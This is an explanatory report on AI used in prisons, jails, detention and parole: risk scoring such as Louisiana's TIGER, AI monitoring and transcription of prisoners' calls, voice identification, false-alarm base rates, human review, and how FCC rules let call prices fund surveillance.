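# AI systems used on people in custody: how they work, how they fail and whose interests they serve

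## People in custody, the systems used on them and what alignment means here

Prisons, jails, immigration detention centres and parole and probation services use artificial intelligence (AI) to transcribe phone calls, estimate how likely people are to commit another crime, watch cells and corridors, and track people after release. In the summer of 2024, Louisiana's prison authorities wrote to tell Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who uses a wheelchair, that he could no longer ask the parole board for early release. A computer program called TIGER had scored him a moderate risk of reoffending, and a new state law barred anyone rated moderate risk or higher from applying. Alexander told ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, that officials said he could do nothing to change the score.

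### Custody and the four parties

Custody here means being held in a prison, jail or detention centre, or living outside one under threat of return. It therefore includes people on parole, probation and electronic monitoring, who live at home but can be locked up for breaking a rule. *Correctional Populations in the United States, 2023* (Gann and Kaeble, 2025), a report for the Justice Department's statistics bureau, gives official definitions of the American terms. Prisons are run by a state or the federal government, and most people in them are serving more than a year. Jails are run by a sheriff, police chief, city or county, and hold people awaiting trial or serving short sentences. Probation is court-ordered supervision, generally in place of incarceration, and parole is conditional release after a prison term. Someone on parole can be incarcerated again for a technical violation, which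 is a breach of the supervision rules that is not itself a crime, such as a missed check-in.

Every system involves four parties. The custodian is the public body or contractor that holds or supervises people and operates the AI. The vendor is the company or nonprofit that builds or sells it. The subject is the person in custody on whom the custodian uses it. An outside party is anyone not in custody whose data the system takes in, such as a mother on the other end of a recorded call. The roles can overlap. Louisiana's corrections department, for example, developed TIGER itself, with researchers from Louisiana State University.

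### How many people

At the end of 2023, American prisons, jails, probation and parole agencies had 5,530,300 people under their authority, about one adult in 48. By Gann and Kaeble's count, 1,852,900 were in prisons or jails and 3,772,000 were on probation or parole, with a small overlap. Most Americans in custody, in the wide sense, are therefore not in prison or jail. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Probation and Parole in the United States, 2024* (2026) puts the number of people supervised in the community at 3,681,900 at the end of 2024, a slight fall on a like-for-like basis.

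*Jail Inmates in 2024* (Zeng, 2026) reports that jails held 658,700 people in mid-2024, 68% of whom had not been convicted. Jails recorded 7.9 million admissions in a year, and the average stay was 31 days, so a person can leave before anyone reads their complaint about a faulty system. About 135,100 people, a fifth of the jail population, were there for violating probation or parole, which suggests that the threat of return to custody is real for people under supervision.

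Those totals leave out most immigration detainees. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) held 65,765 people on 11 July 2026, and 70.6% of them had no criminal conviction, according to TRAC's *Immigration Detention Quick Facts* (2026), a running compilation of government data. ICE was monitoring another 183,181 people outside detention.

Penal Reform International's *Global Prison Trends 2026* (2026) cites a United Nations estimate of 11.7 million people in prison worldwide in 2023, about one in three of them awaiting trial. The exact number depends on how one counts prisoners in closed states. The Institute for Crime & Justice Policy Research's *Prison populations continue to rise in many parts of the world* (2024) found 10.99 million in published counts, and more than 11.5 million after adding estimates for detention centres in China and prison camps in North Korea. These figures exclude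 people on probation or parole.

### Four families of system

| Family | What the system takes in | Decision it feeds |
|---|---|---|
| Communications monitoring | Phone calls, video visits, messages | Whether staff investigate or discipline someone, or pass a recording to police |
| Risk scoring | Age, criminal record, past breaches of parole | Whether someone goes free before trial, gets parole, or goes to a stricter prison |
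| Surveillance inside facilities | Cameras, microphones, body sensors, incident records | Whom staff search, move, isolate or check on |
| Supervision outside | Location signals, phone check-ins, photographs of the face | Whether an officer reports a violation and the person goes back inside |

Some products fit more than one category. The Marshall Project's *From Surveillance to Robot Guards*, an overview of AI in prisons, describes a "violence predictor" that the British government announced in 2025. Like a risk score, it uses a prisoner's age and past violent incidents, but it informs decisions about daily life on the wing. Penal Reform International notes that authorities in China's Fujian province say they are using AI to build a "knowledge graph" of individual prisoners, which they hope will help them predict behaviour and plan how to control it. Data can also pass from one type of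 system to another. Beryl Lipton of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told The Marshall Project that her main concern was how custodians and police store what these tools collect and later feed it into other systems. A misheard phone call could end up in someone's risk file this way.

### False alarms, misses and base rates

A false positive is a case the system flags or rates as high risk when the feared event is not happening or does not happen later. A false negative is a case it passes when the event is happening or does happen later. The number of each depends on how well the system distinguishes cases with the event from cases without it, and on the base rate, which is how common the event is in the whole group.

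Take an invented prison of 1,000 people, 20 of whom will commit a serious assault in the coming year. The base rate is 2%. A prediction tool flags 90% of the people who will commit an assault, and wrongly flags 10% of the people who will not. It catches 18 of the 20 and misses two. It also flags 98 of the other 980. Staff get a list of 116 names, and about 84% of the names belong to people who would have hurt nobody. With a base rate *b*, a detection rate *d* and a false-alarm rate *f*, the share of flags that are right is

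*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

which here is 0.018 / 0.116, or about 16%. If 200 of the 1,000 were going to commit an assault, the share would rise to 69% with no change to the tool at all.

The tool in the example is right about 900 people out of 1,000, so its vendor could truthfully advertise it as 90% accurate, but a tool that never flagged anyone would be 98% accurate. An accuracy figure is close to useless to a buyer who does not also know the base rate and the two error rates.

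Risk scores have a similar problem. Experts told ProPublica that a tool like TIGER can predict that 40 of 100 people will reoffend after release, but cannot identify which 40. Holding all 100 therefore means holding 60 who would not have reoffended, and none of them can prove it without being released. The opposite error is easy to see, because when someone rated safe commits a crime after release, police make an arrest and newspapers may report it. A custodian who learns only from visible errors will keep lowering the score at which people are held.

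### Why mistakes stay uncorrected

An app's maker loses users when people dislike the app, but a vendor whose users are in custody can keep earning from a product that fails them, because they cannot switch to another. In UW News' *Why the technology used by incarcerated people is 'inefficient'* (2026), Yael Eiger, a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Washington who has taught in prisons, describes what happens when someone in custody sends the same message to ten people. One or two get it, another gets it ten days late, and five messages are rejected without a reason. The sender pays for all ten. Eiger says that a single company, Securus, "basically owns the market". Her example concerns messaging in general, not AI, but the same commercial logic applies to AI.

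Being able to refuse is another ordinary check on a system. When a patient declines a treatment, the doctor has to explain it, and researchers can compare people who declined with people who accepted. A prisoner who objects to call monitoring can only hang up and lose contact with family, and the relative on the line faces the same choice. Someone on parole who cuts off an ankle monitor breaks the conditions of release. When nobody opts out, the custodian never has to justify the system to the people under it, and evaluators lose a natural comparison group.

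The custodian buys the AI systems used on people in custody. Eiger collected sales literature at a trade expo where companies pitch to prison and police officials. One product on show was AIDA, a booth in which incarcerated people talk to a chatbot instead of a caseworker. The officials choosing the booth would not use it themselves. Penal Reform International observes that private firms supply much prison technology and that their profit motives may not match a prison's operational needs or legal duties. A complaint from someone in custody can affect the contract only if it reaches the purchaser. People in custody usually can't vote for the officials who oversee the purchaser either, because nearly every American state bars people in prison for a felony from voting, and immigration detainees are not citizens.

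People need information, and usually a lawyer, to contest a result. Alexander, who cannot read or write, told ProPublica in answers dictated to a fellow prisoner, "We have no idea of how they come up with these scores". The corrections department refused to let reporters interview him in person or by phone, and did not answer their questions about its use of the tool. American law gives people no general right to a government-paid lawyer at a parole hearing or in an immigration case. When people do have a lawyer, their conversations may go through the system they are disputing. The Marshall Project reports lawsuits in several states alleging that Securus recorded privileged calls between lawyers and clients. The company has settled some of the lawsuits and denies recording such calls on purpose.

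People in custody may not be believed when they report a system's error. A driver who says a navigation app sent her down a closed road has no obvious motive to lie, but a man under curfew who says his monitor recorded him on the wrong street does, and his report sounds the same whether or not it is true. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence, also weighs against him. Some people may stop reporting errors altogether. *The System Will Choose Security Over Humanity Every Time* (2026), a study from Eiger's university, drew on focus groups and interviews with 17 formerly incarcerated people and relatives. Participants described shifting, arbitrary censorship and pervasive surveillance, which fed self-doubt and a mistrust of technology. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but self-doubt can make it harder to complain.

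These obstacles are lower for some people than for others. People on probation or parole can often see a lawyer or a reporter freely, and many can vote, though they still cannot leave or refuse. Custodians also have reasons to want some errors fixed, since false alarms waste officers' time and a missed assault may injure an officer. Those reasons do not apply to errors that harm only the subject. The state does pay to hold a man it could safely have released, but it does not record the expense as a mistake.

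### Alignment, and two questions about it

Alignment is the fit between what an AI system does and the aims or interests it ought to serve. Discussions of consumer AI often start from what the user wants. In custody, the user is the custodian but the person held has the most to lose, so it helps to ask two separate questions.

A system may not do what the custodian wants. The designers may have given it the wrong objective, as when a jail that wants fewer suicides buys a tool that predicts rule-breaking. The code may be faulty, as when the formula is right but a programmer has typed in a wrong weight, so that every score is wrong even though the screen looks normal. Or the system may rely on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the custodian cares about. No custodian can observe every crime, so risk tools use new arrests or convictions instead, and those depend on where the police are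 as well as on what people do. Megan Stevenson, an economist at the University of Virginia School of Law, told ProPublica that Black and white Americans use illegal drugs at roughly the same rate, but that Black people are arrested and convicted more because police patrol their neighbourhoods more heavily. A tool that predicts drug arrests is therefore partly predicting policing, and will give different scores to people who behave alike.

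*Should the system serve what the custodian wants?* TIGER's designers meant it to steer counselling, therapy and job training towards the people most likely to return to prison. Legislators then used the same score to bar people from parole. Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara (2026) write in *Louisiana's Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More* that the governor thereby "largely ceded the parole board's power to an algorithm". This change did not result from a bug. People who think the state should hold higher-risk prisoners for their full terms will consider this a proper use of the tool, while those who think a prisoner must be able to earn release will not, and testing the score's accuracy cannot settle their disagreement.

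The distinction matters in practice because the two problems need different remedies. If a system falls short of what its custodian wants, better data or corrected code will help, and the custodian has some reason to pay for them. If the custodian's aim is wrong, the same improvements make things worse. For example, if a jail wants to find out which detainees complain to reporters, a more accurate call monitor will identify more of them.

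Sometimes the custodian and the person in custody want the same thing. Penal Reform International describes a pilot in Haiti, the Central African Republic and Mozambique that used AI to read chest X-rays for tuberculosis. The pilot screened 15,000 people in prison, and staff immediately isolated the roughly 1,500 identified as presumptive cases. Few people would object to finding tuberculosis in a crowded prison, but a prisoner in isolation would want to know how many of the 1,500 had the disease and how quickly the others were released from isolation.

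## How AI monitors prison phone calls and messages

American prisons and jails have recorded phone calls for decades, but staff had time to play back only a few of the recordings. Monitoring software transcribes every recording and searches the text, so staff no longer need a reason to suspect someone before going through their calls. Vendors also sell it for video visits, emails and text messages.

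In a hypothetical case, a man awaiting trial in a county jail has no money left on his phone account, so he uses another man's personal identification number (PIN), the code that identifies a caller's account. He phones his sister and asks her in Spanish to tell *la mara* that he misses them. *Mara* can mean a gang or a group of friends, and he means his friends. The software records, transcribes and translates the call, flags it if the text looks suspicious, and compares his voice with that of the PIN's owner. An error at one step carries into the next, including the last, when a staff member reviews the flag and may open an investigation, discipline him or send the recording to a prosecutor.

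### Systems in use and on order

The Marshall Project reports that LEO Technologies began marketing its call-monitoring tool, Verus, in 2017. The early version sent recordings to Amazon's speech-to-text service and searched the transcripts for keywords. By February 2022 the company said it had scanned close to 300 million minutes of calls, according to Thomson Reuters Foundation's *U.S. prisoner surveillance tech faces crackdown calls* (2022). By 2026 the company put the total at 4.2 billion minutes, and Verus was running in more than 250 facilities.

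In May 2026 LEO won a five-year contract worth more than $106 million from the Federal Bureau of Prisons, its largest known customer. According to Correctional News' *Federal Bureau of Prisons Selects Leo Technologies for 5-Year, $106 Million Contract*, Verus will transcribe, translate, search and analyse prisoners' communications. In a 2025 request to vendors, the bureau had asked for a system to cover calls and electronic messages across its 120 institutions, with risk-based scoring and link analysis, which maps who is in touch with whom. Link analysis means that a transcription error can cast suspicion on the people a prisoner phones as well as on the prisoner.

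After Amazon's service produces a transcript, the current version of LEO's Verus software does more than match words. It uses generative AI to find context, coded language, relationships and possible threats, according to Biometric Update's *LEO Technologies extends prison surveillance from calls to voices, faces, and behavior*.

Securus, one of the two companies that dominate the American prison phone market, has built its own detection model. It began developing the model in 2023 with its archive of recorded calls, and trained one version on seven years of calls from Texas prisons, according to Prison Phone Justice's *An AI Model from Securus Aims to Expand Phone Call Monitoring*. It has also piloted a broader model at sites it refuses to name. Securus's president, Kevin Elder, says the tool can detect "when crimes are being thought about or contemplated". Rights advocates say the callers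 never agreed to let Securus train AI on their conversations.

Smaller custodians are also buying these systems. Ohio's legislature set aside $1 million in 2025 for software to transcribe and analyse every prisoner's calls. In August 2026 the sheriff of Orleans Parish, Louisiana, signed a contract with Bancroft Global to monitor calls from the parish jail, where ten people had escaped the year before. WRNO's *OPSO To Use AI System At Jail To Monitor Inmates' Communications* (2026) reports that the sheriff aims to gather information about criminal networks and to find corrupt deputies who smuggle contraband. The second aim is unusual because it is directed at the custodian's own staff.

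ICE is at an earlier stage. In October 2026 it asked vendors for information about a system that would combine voice identification, video analysis and detention records to reconstruct what detainees did (Kimery, 2026, *ICE seeks voice biometrics to identify detainees, outside callers*). It has not yet bought anything under this request. ICE wants to build voice profiles from calls already in its archives, including profiles of the people outside who answered. When a prospective contractor asked how long ICE would keep the profiles, the agency replied that it had not specified a period (Manríquez, 2026, *ICE Plans AI Spy Tools Targeting Detainees*).

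### Turning speech into text

Researchers measure transcription by its word error rate. They count the words that the software got wrong (*S*), left out (*D*) and added (*I*), and divide by the number of words the speaker actually said (*N*):

word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

The measure counts every wrong word equally. If a man says "he said he didn't do it" and the transcript reads "he said he did do it", only one word in six is wrong, but the transcript contains an accusation. Because added words count as errors, the rate can exceed 100%.

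No vendor appears to have published an error rate for prison calls, so the best available guide is research on other speech. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested four commercial speech-recognition systems, including the Amazon service that Verus uses. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) compared newer models by the speaker's ethnicity and accent. *Responsible ASR* (Godambe, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) used real customer-service calls in India, and *TeleASR-Amharic* (2026) measured how a poor phone line affects the transcription of Amharic, an Ethiopian language. Every error rate in the table is calculated by word.

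| Study and system | Speech | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scott and colleagues: Amazon Transcribe | Word lists read aloud, clear recording | White 7%, African American 9%, Yakama (a Native American people) 12%, Mexican American 13% |
| *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*: Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | Speakers grouped by ethnicity | White 2.8%, Black 8.5% |
| Godambe and colleagues: Google's telephone model | Real phone conversations | Indian English 27.2%, Hindi 36.9% |
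| *TeleASR-Amharic*: Ethio-ASR-Amharic | Amharic, studio audio and then a 2G line that loses data | 40.57%, rising to 79.36% |

Amazon's reassuring figures come from 16 people reading set phrases in 2022, which is very different from two relatives talking over each other on a jail phone. Scott and colleagues cite a 2020 study of five earlier commercial systems, whose error rates averaged 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers.

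Newer models make far fewer errors for both Black and white speakers, but the improvement is uneven. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* reports that an older model, wav2vec2-large, had error rates of 41.6% for Black speakers and 26.3% for white speakers. Qwen3-ASR had lower error rates for both groups, but its rate for Black speakers was three times its rate for white speakers, up from 1.6 times with the older model. Whisper large-v3, a free model from OpenAI, came close to parity at 10.2% and 9.4%. A jail that chose Whisper over Qwen3-ASR because its error rates are more equal would get worse transcripts of both Black and white callers, so a buyer needs to see each group's error rate as well as the gap.

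In several of these tests, phone audio caused more errors than accent did. An ordinary phone line carries only a narrow band of sound, which removes much of what distinguishes one consonant from another. Godambe and colleagues found that even Google's model for telephone speech got more than a quarter of the words wrong in Indian English. Error rates were higher for customers, who often called from noisy places, than for agents in their offices, and a jail dayroom is probably noisier than either. If a quarter of words are wrong at random, a given three-word phrase has only about a 42% chance of being transcribed correctly.

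Vendors can make far fewer errors if they train on the right recordings. Godambe and colleagues trained on 50 hours of transcribed calls and several hundred more hours that software had labelled, which reduced error to 12.3% for Indian English and 16.6% for Hindi. A company with billions of minutes of prison calls could do the same, and may have. The gains would be smallest for languages that few people in custody speak, a limit that matters most in immigration detention.

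Some transcription models also write sentences that nobody spoke. Most of the evidence concerns Whisper. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) describes a 2024 study that used the model to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a research collection of recordings of people with language disorders. About 1% of the transcriptions contained whole invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of those inventions were harmful, for example because they described violence or made up an association between people.

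That 1% is a share of audio clips. Pullen, a law student writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, applies it to whole calls, which are much longer, and concludes that two million calls would contain 20,000 inventions. If software split a 15-minute call into 30-second pieces, and each had an independent 1% chance of containing an invention, about 26% of calls would contain at least one. Neither number is an estimate for prisons, because the recordings behind the 1% were unusual and Verus uses Amazon's service instead of Whisper.

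Silence and background noise make the problem worse. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a test in which Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of clips that contained no speech. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) found rates between 73.6% and 95.2% across four sets of test noise. These figures are also percentages of clips, and cover only clips without speech. Much of the invented text is filler or subtitle-style phrases that would incriminate nobody, and a careful vendor can remove silent stretches before transcription. A custodian can only find out whether its vendor does this by asking.

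### Translation and flagging

Even if the software transcribes the man's Spanish perfectly, an automatic translation could turn his message into "tell the gang I miss them". A human interpreter could note that the word translated as "gang" has two meanings, but translation software usually gives one version without a warning.

In October 2026, Russia's prison service proposed replacing some interpreters with automatic transcription and translation. Its draft order would let staff in prisons and pre-trial detention centres rely on these tools for calls in foreign languages wherever the equipment exists, according to Мамонова's *ФСИН предложила новый порядок звонков по телефону для заключенных в колониях* (2026). At present the authorities bring in an interpreter at public expense when no member of staff speaks the language. Convicted prisoners get twelve 15-minute calls a year, according to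 Коммерсантъ's *ФСИН предложила изменить правила общения осужденных с родственниками по телефону* (2026). Automatic translation could make those calls easier to arrange for people whose language no local interpreter speaks, but they would have to trust its accuracy. Радио Свобода's *Во ФСИН предложили использовать ИИ для анализа разговоров заключённых* reports a separate proposal within the service to use AI to detect signs of aggression in prisoners' conversations.

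Once calls are transcribed, software selects which ones staff should see. A keyword search is crude but easy to check, because anyone can see which word triggered it. A Thomson Reuters Foundation investigation, published in The Japan Times in 2021 and based on emails and contracts from eight American states, showed that officials in Suffolk County, New York, had searched for "mara", which also has an innocent meaning. Officials elsewhere identified calls that mentioned the Spanish word for lawyer. LEO circulated a table of thousands of calls from spring 2020 that contained words such as "cough" and "infection".

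A language model can use context, so it may recognise that two people are discussing a film rather than planning a robbery. It may also catch a threat that contains no listed word. But a tool for finding coded language has to treat some ordinary sentences as suspicious, and a man who asked his mother about a birthday cake cannot easily prove that he wasn't speaking in code. If a vendor trains its model on calls that led to past investigations, the model learns which conversations investigators pursued, which is a proxy for crime that reflects the investigators' habits.

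Some flags are accurate but still objectionable. In Suffolk County, Verus flagged a call in which a man told his father that the jail was covering up a COVID-19 outbreak and discussed contacting the media. A report on the call went to nearly a dozen jail staff and LEO employees. In Calhoun County, Alabama, the authorities searched for calls in which prisoners praised the jail's cleanliness, hoping to use them against lawsuits. A LEO executive then cited this example in a sales pitch to the jail in Chicago. Better transcription would have made the searches in both counties more effective. Stephanie Krent, a lawyer at the Knight First Amendment Institute, said it "is not a legitimate goal" to protect the reputations of the people who run a jail.

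### Matching a voice to a name

A voiceprint is a stored numerical profile of a voice. To identify a speaker, software makes a profile from the call, measures how closely it resembles stored ones, and reports a match when the similarity passes a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but causes the software to miss more real ones. Background noise, illness and a bad line can change how someone sounds.

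In an undated statement, LEO Technologies said that Verus was neither voice recognition software nor a "biometrics-based tool". The company said the software dealt only with the words in the transcript, "not the caller's identity", and presented this as a reason to consider it unbiased. In July 2026 LEO launched Verus Voice AI, which identifies callers by voice. The earlier statement may well have been accurate about the earlier product, but a sheriff who assured families that the jail's system could not recognise their voices would now have to check whether that was still true.

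LEO Technologies' new voice tool is mainly meant to catch people using someone else's PIN. Correctional News' *LEO Technologies Launches Verus Voice AI Tool to Detect PIN Abuse* describes a system that continuously builds identities across calls and alerts staff when a voice does not appear to fit the account. LEO also advertises a much broader use. On its product page, quoted in The Next Web's *A new AI listens to every prison call*, the company invites agencies to upload any voice sample and search for matches "across all conversations".

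Searching an archive for an unknown speaker is far more error-prone than checking that a caller's voice matches their PIN account. Suppose the software wrongly matches one in every 1,000 pairs of different speakers. A PIN check compares the caller with one stored voice, so an impostor has a 0.1% chance of passing as the account's owner. A search of 200,000 stored voices would return about 200 wrong names. Archives this large exist. The Next Web notes that by 2019 American institutions had collected hundreds of thousands of voiceprints, many from people awaiting trial.

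The Next Web also reports that a sergeant in Fort Bend County, Texas, reviewed matches from Investigator Pro, an older Securus product. The software gave one match a score of 83 percent and two others scores of 55 and 45 percent. The sergeant passed the recordings to prosecutors but conceded that a defence lawyer might dispute the matches. A similarity score of 55 percent does not necessarily mean a 55 percent chance that the speaker is the suspect. To work out that chance, a prosecutor would need the software's error rates on jail calls and the number of voices it had searched.

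People on the call who are not in custody face the same risk. LEO has not said whether Verus Voice AI stores the voices of relatives and friends, or for how long. In the invented call, the system could make a voiceprint of the sister because she answered the phone.

### Why most flags would be wrong

People rarely discuss crimes in ordinary conversation, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 calls in an archive of 1,000,000 concern a planned crime. A detector that catches 90% of those calls and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 90 calls correctly and 9,999 wrongly.

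| | Calls | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a planned crime | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| About anything else | 999,900 | 9,999 | 989,901 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,089 | 989,911 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 flags, or 0.9%, are correct. If the detector wrongly flagged one innocent call in 1,000, about 8% of its flags would be correct. For roughly half to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one innocent call in 10,000.

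The hypothetical base rate is plausible. Suffolk County ran more than 2.5 million calls through Verus between April 2019 and May 2020, which produced 96 "actionable intelligence reports". That is about one report for every 26,000 calls, or 38 per million. Staff may have missed some plots, and they also pursued matters such as benefit fraud, so the count is not a measure of crime, but it suggests that useful calls are very rare.

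### What human review can repair

LEO says qualified staff must review Voice AI findings before anyone acts on them, and Securus says human agents look at what its model flags. Good review can remove many errors. Someone who plays the recording can hear that a sentence in the transcript was never spoken, and a Spanish speaker who listens to the whole invented call will probably realise the man is talking about friends.

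If each of the 10,089 flagged calls lasts 15 minutes, however, listening to all of them would take one person about 2,500 hours, more than a year's work. Staff under that pressure will be tempted to read the transcript instead, but someone who reads only "tell the gang I miss them" is checking the software's flag against the software's own transcript. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output, also makes reviewers more likely to confirm false flags. If they confirmed all 90 true flags and just 5% of the false ones, they would pass on about 500 innocent calls, and about 85% of the confirmed flags would be wrong.

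Extra information can make a reviewer more confident in a wrong answer. In the invented call, the voice check is correct that the man used someone else's PIN, but he did so because he had run out of money. A reviewer who sees both alerts may conclude that he hid his identity to contact a gang.

Human review cannot prevent some harms. Reviewers never hear the ten calls that the detector missed. To check the 9,999 innocent conversations that it flagged, they have to listen to them, which invades the speakers' privacy. And a reviewer who works for the jail may not object when the software flags a complaint about the jail.

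In a criminal trial, the defence can ask the court to play the recording and can challenge the transcript, but a note in an intelligence file may never get that scrutiny. Suffolk County's documents show that LEO's clients, prospective clients and more than two dozen law enforcement and immigration bodies shared intelligence from Verus. Beryl Lipton of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said people often cannot find out whether they are on a list of suspected gang associates or how to get off it.

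### Evidence that monitoring helps

Custodians are trying to solve real problems. People in custody have used phones to intimidate witnesses, harass victims of domestic violence and arrange smuggling. Phone minutes also serve as currency inside, so people trade PINs and sometimes seize them by force. If another prisoner takes a man's PIN, the man loses his calls to his family and may get blamed for what the thief says. An accurate voice check would protect him.

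Evidence that AI monitoring reduces these harms is thin. LEO says information from Verus helped investigators in two kidnapping and murder cases in 2019. Securus says its monitoring has helped stop human trafficking, smuggling and gang activity, but gave no specific examples of AI's role, according to Scripps News' *AI is now screening prison communications to forecast crimes*. In Suffolk County, undersheriff Kevin Catalina said Verus had solved and prevented violent crimes, but did not say how many people had faced discipline or charges because of its leads.

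Suicide prevention is the most appealing claim, since here the custodian and the person in custody usually want the same thing. LEO says Verus was involved in 88 suicide prevention incidents in 2019, and Catalina told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that it had helped prevent 86 suicides in his county in under three years. The county's number is hard to take literally, because it is about a quarter of the roughly 350 suicides recorded in all American jails in 2019. It more likely counts the times staff acted on a worrying call. Some of those people may well be alive because of Verus, but nobody can say how many without comparing similar jails with and without it. Chicago's jail considered a Verus pilot to detect self-harm but decided it cost too much.

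False alarms about suicide can also do harm. A mistaken flag takes a few minutes if staff respond by talking to the person, but if they put him in a bare cell under observation, people will learn not to mention despair on the phone.

### Calls to lawyers

Conversations between lawyers and clients are confidential, and an accused person who cannot speak freely to a lawyer cannot prepare a proper defence. Phone systems usually protect these calls by keeping a list of lawyers' numbers and not recording calls to them. Securus says its users can mark lawyers' numbers as private and that it deletes "inadvertent" recordings immediately. The list fails if a lawyer calls from an unregistered mobile phone or someone enters a number incorrectly.

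Pullen describes defence attorneys who discovered such failures only when they found recordings of their own confidential calls among the documents that prosecutors had handed over. A 2018 lawsuit against Securus alleged that the company had stored recordings and transcripts of protected calls. Securus settled, and the facility later renewed its contract with the company, according to *The System Will Choose Security Over Humanity Every Time*.

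AI makes each failure more serious. A confidential call recorded by mistake used to be one of thousands that nobody would play. Software that transcribes every call makes that one searchable by name or topic, and deleting the audio does not help if a transcript or alert survives elsewhere. LEO has said that Verus "cannot access or monitor privileged communications", but that can only be true of calls that the phone system has correctly kept out. A search for the Spanish word for lawyer will also find calls in which a man tells his wife what his lawyer advised, and the list does not protect those calls.

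### What callers stop saying

A recorded message usually warns both people that the facility records and monitors the call. LEO treats staying on the line as consent, although refusing means losing the call. Callers may therefore watch what they say. Participants in *The System Will Choose Security Over Humanity Every Time* said that surveillance and changing rules strained their relationships, but the interviews cannot show how much callers hold back or whether AI has made this worse.

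If the effect is large, monitoring may undermine its own purpose. The same study cites research linking contact with one's community to better mental health, less misconduct in custody and less reoffending. LEO's case for health monitoring also depends on people speaking openly. The company argued that people in custody often fear retaliation if they tell staff about medical needs, and that they "may speak more frankly" to friends and family. Once they know that software passes those conversations to the same staff, they have a reason to be less frank. People planning serious crimes have an even stronger reason, and some can switch to a smuggled mobile phone, which the system does not cover.

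## Who pays for call monitoring and who controls the recordings

People in county jails or their families usually pay for phone calls by the minute, and part of the price can go towards the software that searches their conversations. The sheriff chooses the phone company and the company stores the recordings, and families have no say in either the choice or the storage.

### How a company wins a jail's phones

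A prison or jail normally gives one company the right to run its phones, so people held there cannot choose another provider. For decades, companies competed for these contracts by offering the prison or jail a share of the call revenue, known as a site commission. Communications Daily's *Fight Continues Over July Order Lowering Prison-Calling Costs* (2025) quotes a court brief in which three advocacy groups said the companies passed this cost on to prisoners and their families, whom the brief called "a captive market". Companies also offered surveillance. Prison Policy Initiative's *Bowing to pressure from jails and companies, FCC raises phone rate caps* describes call-monitoring technology as a kickback that jails used to receive.

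In a hypothetical jail, 300 people each talk for 20 minutes a day, or 2.19 million minutes a year in total. Company A charges 20 cents a minute and offers the sheriff half. Families pay $438,000 a year, of which the sheriff gets $219,000. Company B charges 10 cents and offers the sheriff nothing. Families would pay half as much with Company B, but the sheriff, who signs the contract, would lose $219,000. Free monitoring software would make Company A's bid even more attractive to the sheriff. If the software wrongly flags a call, jail staff lose some time, while the caller may face an investigation.

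Custodians sometimes pay for monitoring from public funds, as Ohio is doing with the $1 million its legislature set aside. Even then, the people on the calls bear the consequences of any monitoring errors.

### Whether call prices may cover surveillance

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone companies, caps the price of these calls. The Martha Wright-Reed Act of January 2023 requires it to ensure that prices are "just and reasonable" and that the companies are paid fairly. The act also extended the FCC's power to video calls and calls within a single state, and requires it to consider the cost of safety and security measures "necessary" to provide the service. Searching calls for evidence of crime may be one of those measures, or it could count as police work paid for by families. Appeal judges considered what "necessary" covers at an October 2025 hearing,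 according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Urges Court to Pause Prison Phone Case as Agency Changes Rules* (2025).

To set a cap, the FCC adds up the companies' costs and divides by the minutes people talked. It makes a low and a high estimate of the cost per minute and picks a figure in between. In its 2024 order, the FCC said prices should cover only costs that were "used and useful" in providing calls. Companies had reported $569.9 million in security costs for 2022, according to the FCC's *Incarcerated People's Communications Services; Implementation of the Martha Wright-Reed Act* (2025). The 2024 low estimate included $196 million of this for "communication security services", such as blocking forbidden numbers, and a few thousand dollars for complying with federal wiretap law. Only the high estimate included the other $374 million, of which $289 million was for recording, monitoring and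 voice identification.

Those sums are rough because the companies sorted their own spending into categories, and the FCC later conceded that it could not check whether they had done so consistently.

The 2024 order also banned site commissions. Companies had to comply in stages between January 2025 and April 2026, and some corrections officials objected. The sheriff of Baxter County, Arkansas, whose jail holds about 100 people, shut off its phones on 30 March 2025. *When Phone Calls Are Shut Off for Prisoners* (Quandt, 2026) describes the case of Ian Tice, who spent three months there awaiting trial. His two younger children had no contact with him, because the phones were off and the jail bars children under seven from visiting.

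In June 2025, FCC staff postponed the price caps and the ban on commissions until April 2027, citing Baxter County and reports from the industry. Pay Tel, a phone company, had stopped serving four small jails where it said it would lose money under the new caps. Securus said at least 18 of its customers could not afford their usual security tools and were cutting back. The staff also suggested, without mentioning false alarms, that the FCC consider how its rules could support AI and pattern recognition, which "could bring significant public interest benefits".

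Opponents replied that the evidence of closures was anecdotal and that the caps probably had little to do with them. Worth Rises, an American group that campaigns for prisoners' rights, calculated that about three-quarters of the country's prisons already charged no more than the 2024 caps, according to Filter's *Piece by Piece, FCC Dismantles Its Prison and Jail Phone Call Price Caps*. This is good evidence that most prisons could operate under the caps, but much weaker evidence that small jails could, because their fixed costs are spread over fewer calls.

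The full commission replaced the caps in October 2025, before the postponement ran out. The FCC now counts every reported security cost in both estimates. It reasoned that some services have two purposes, as when a monitoring system may both help investigators and stop calls to blocked numbers, and that it could not separate their costs with the data it had. Advocates called this a reversal based on almost no new facts. The FCC answered that it could not wait for more jails to lose their phones. But if the costs can't be separated, counting all of them makes families pay for any police work they include.

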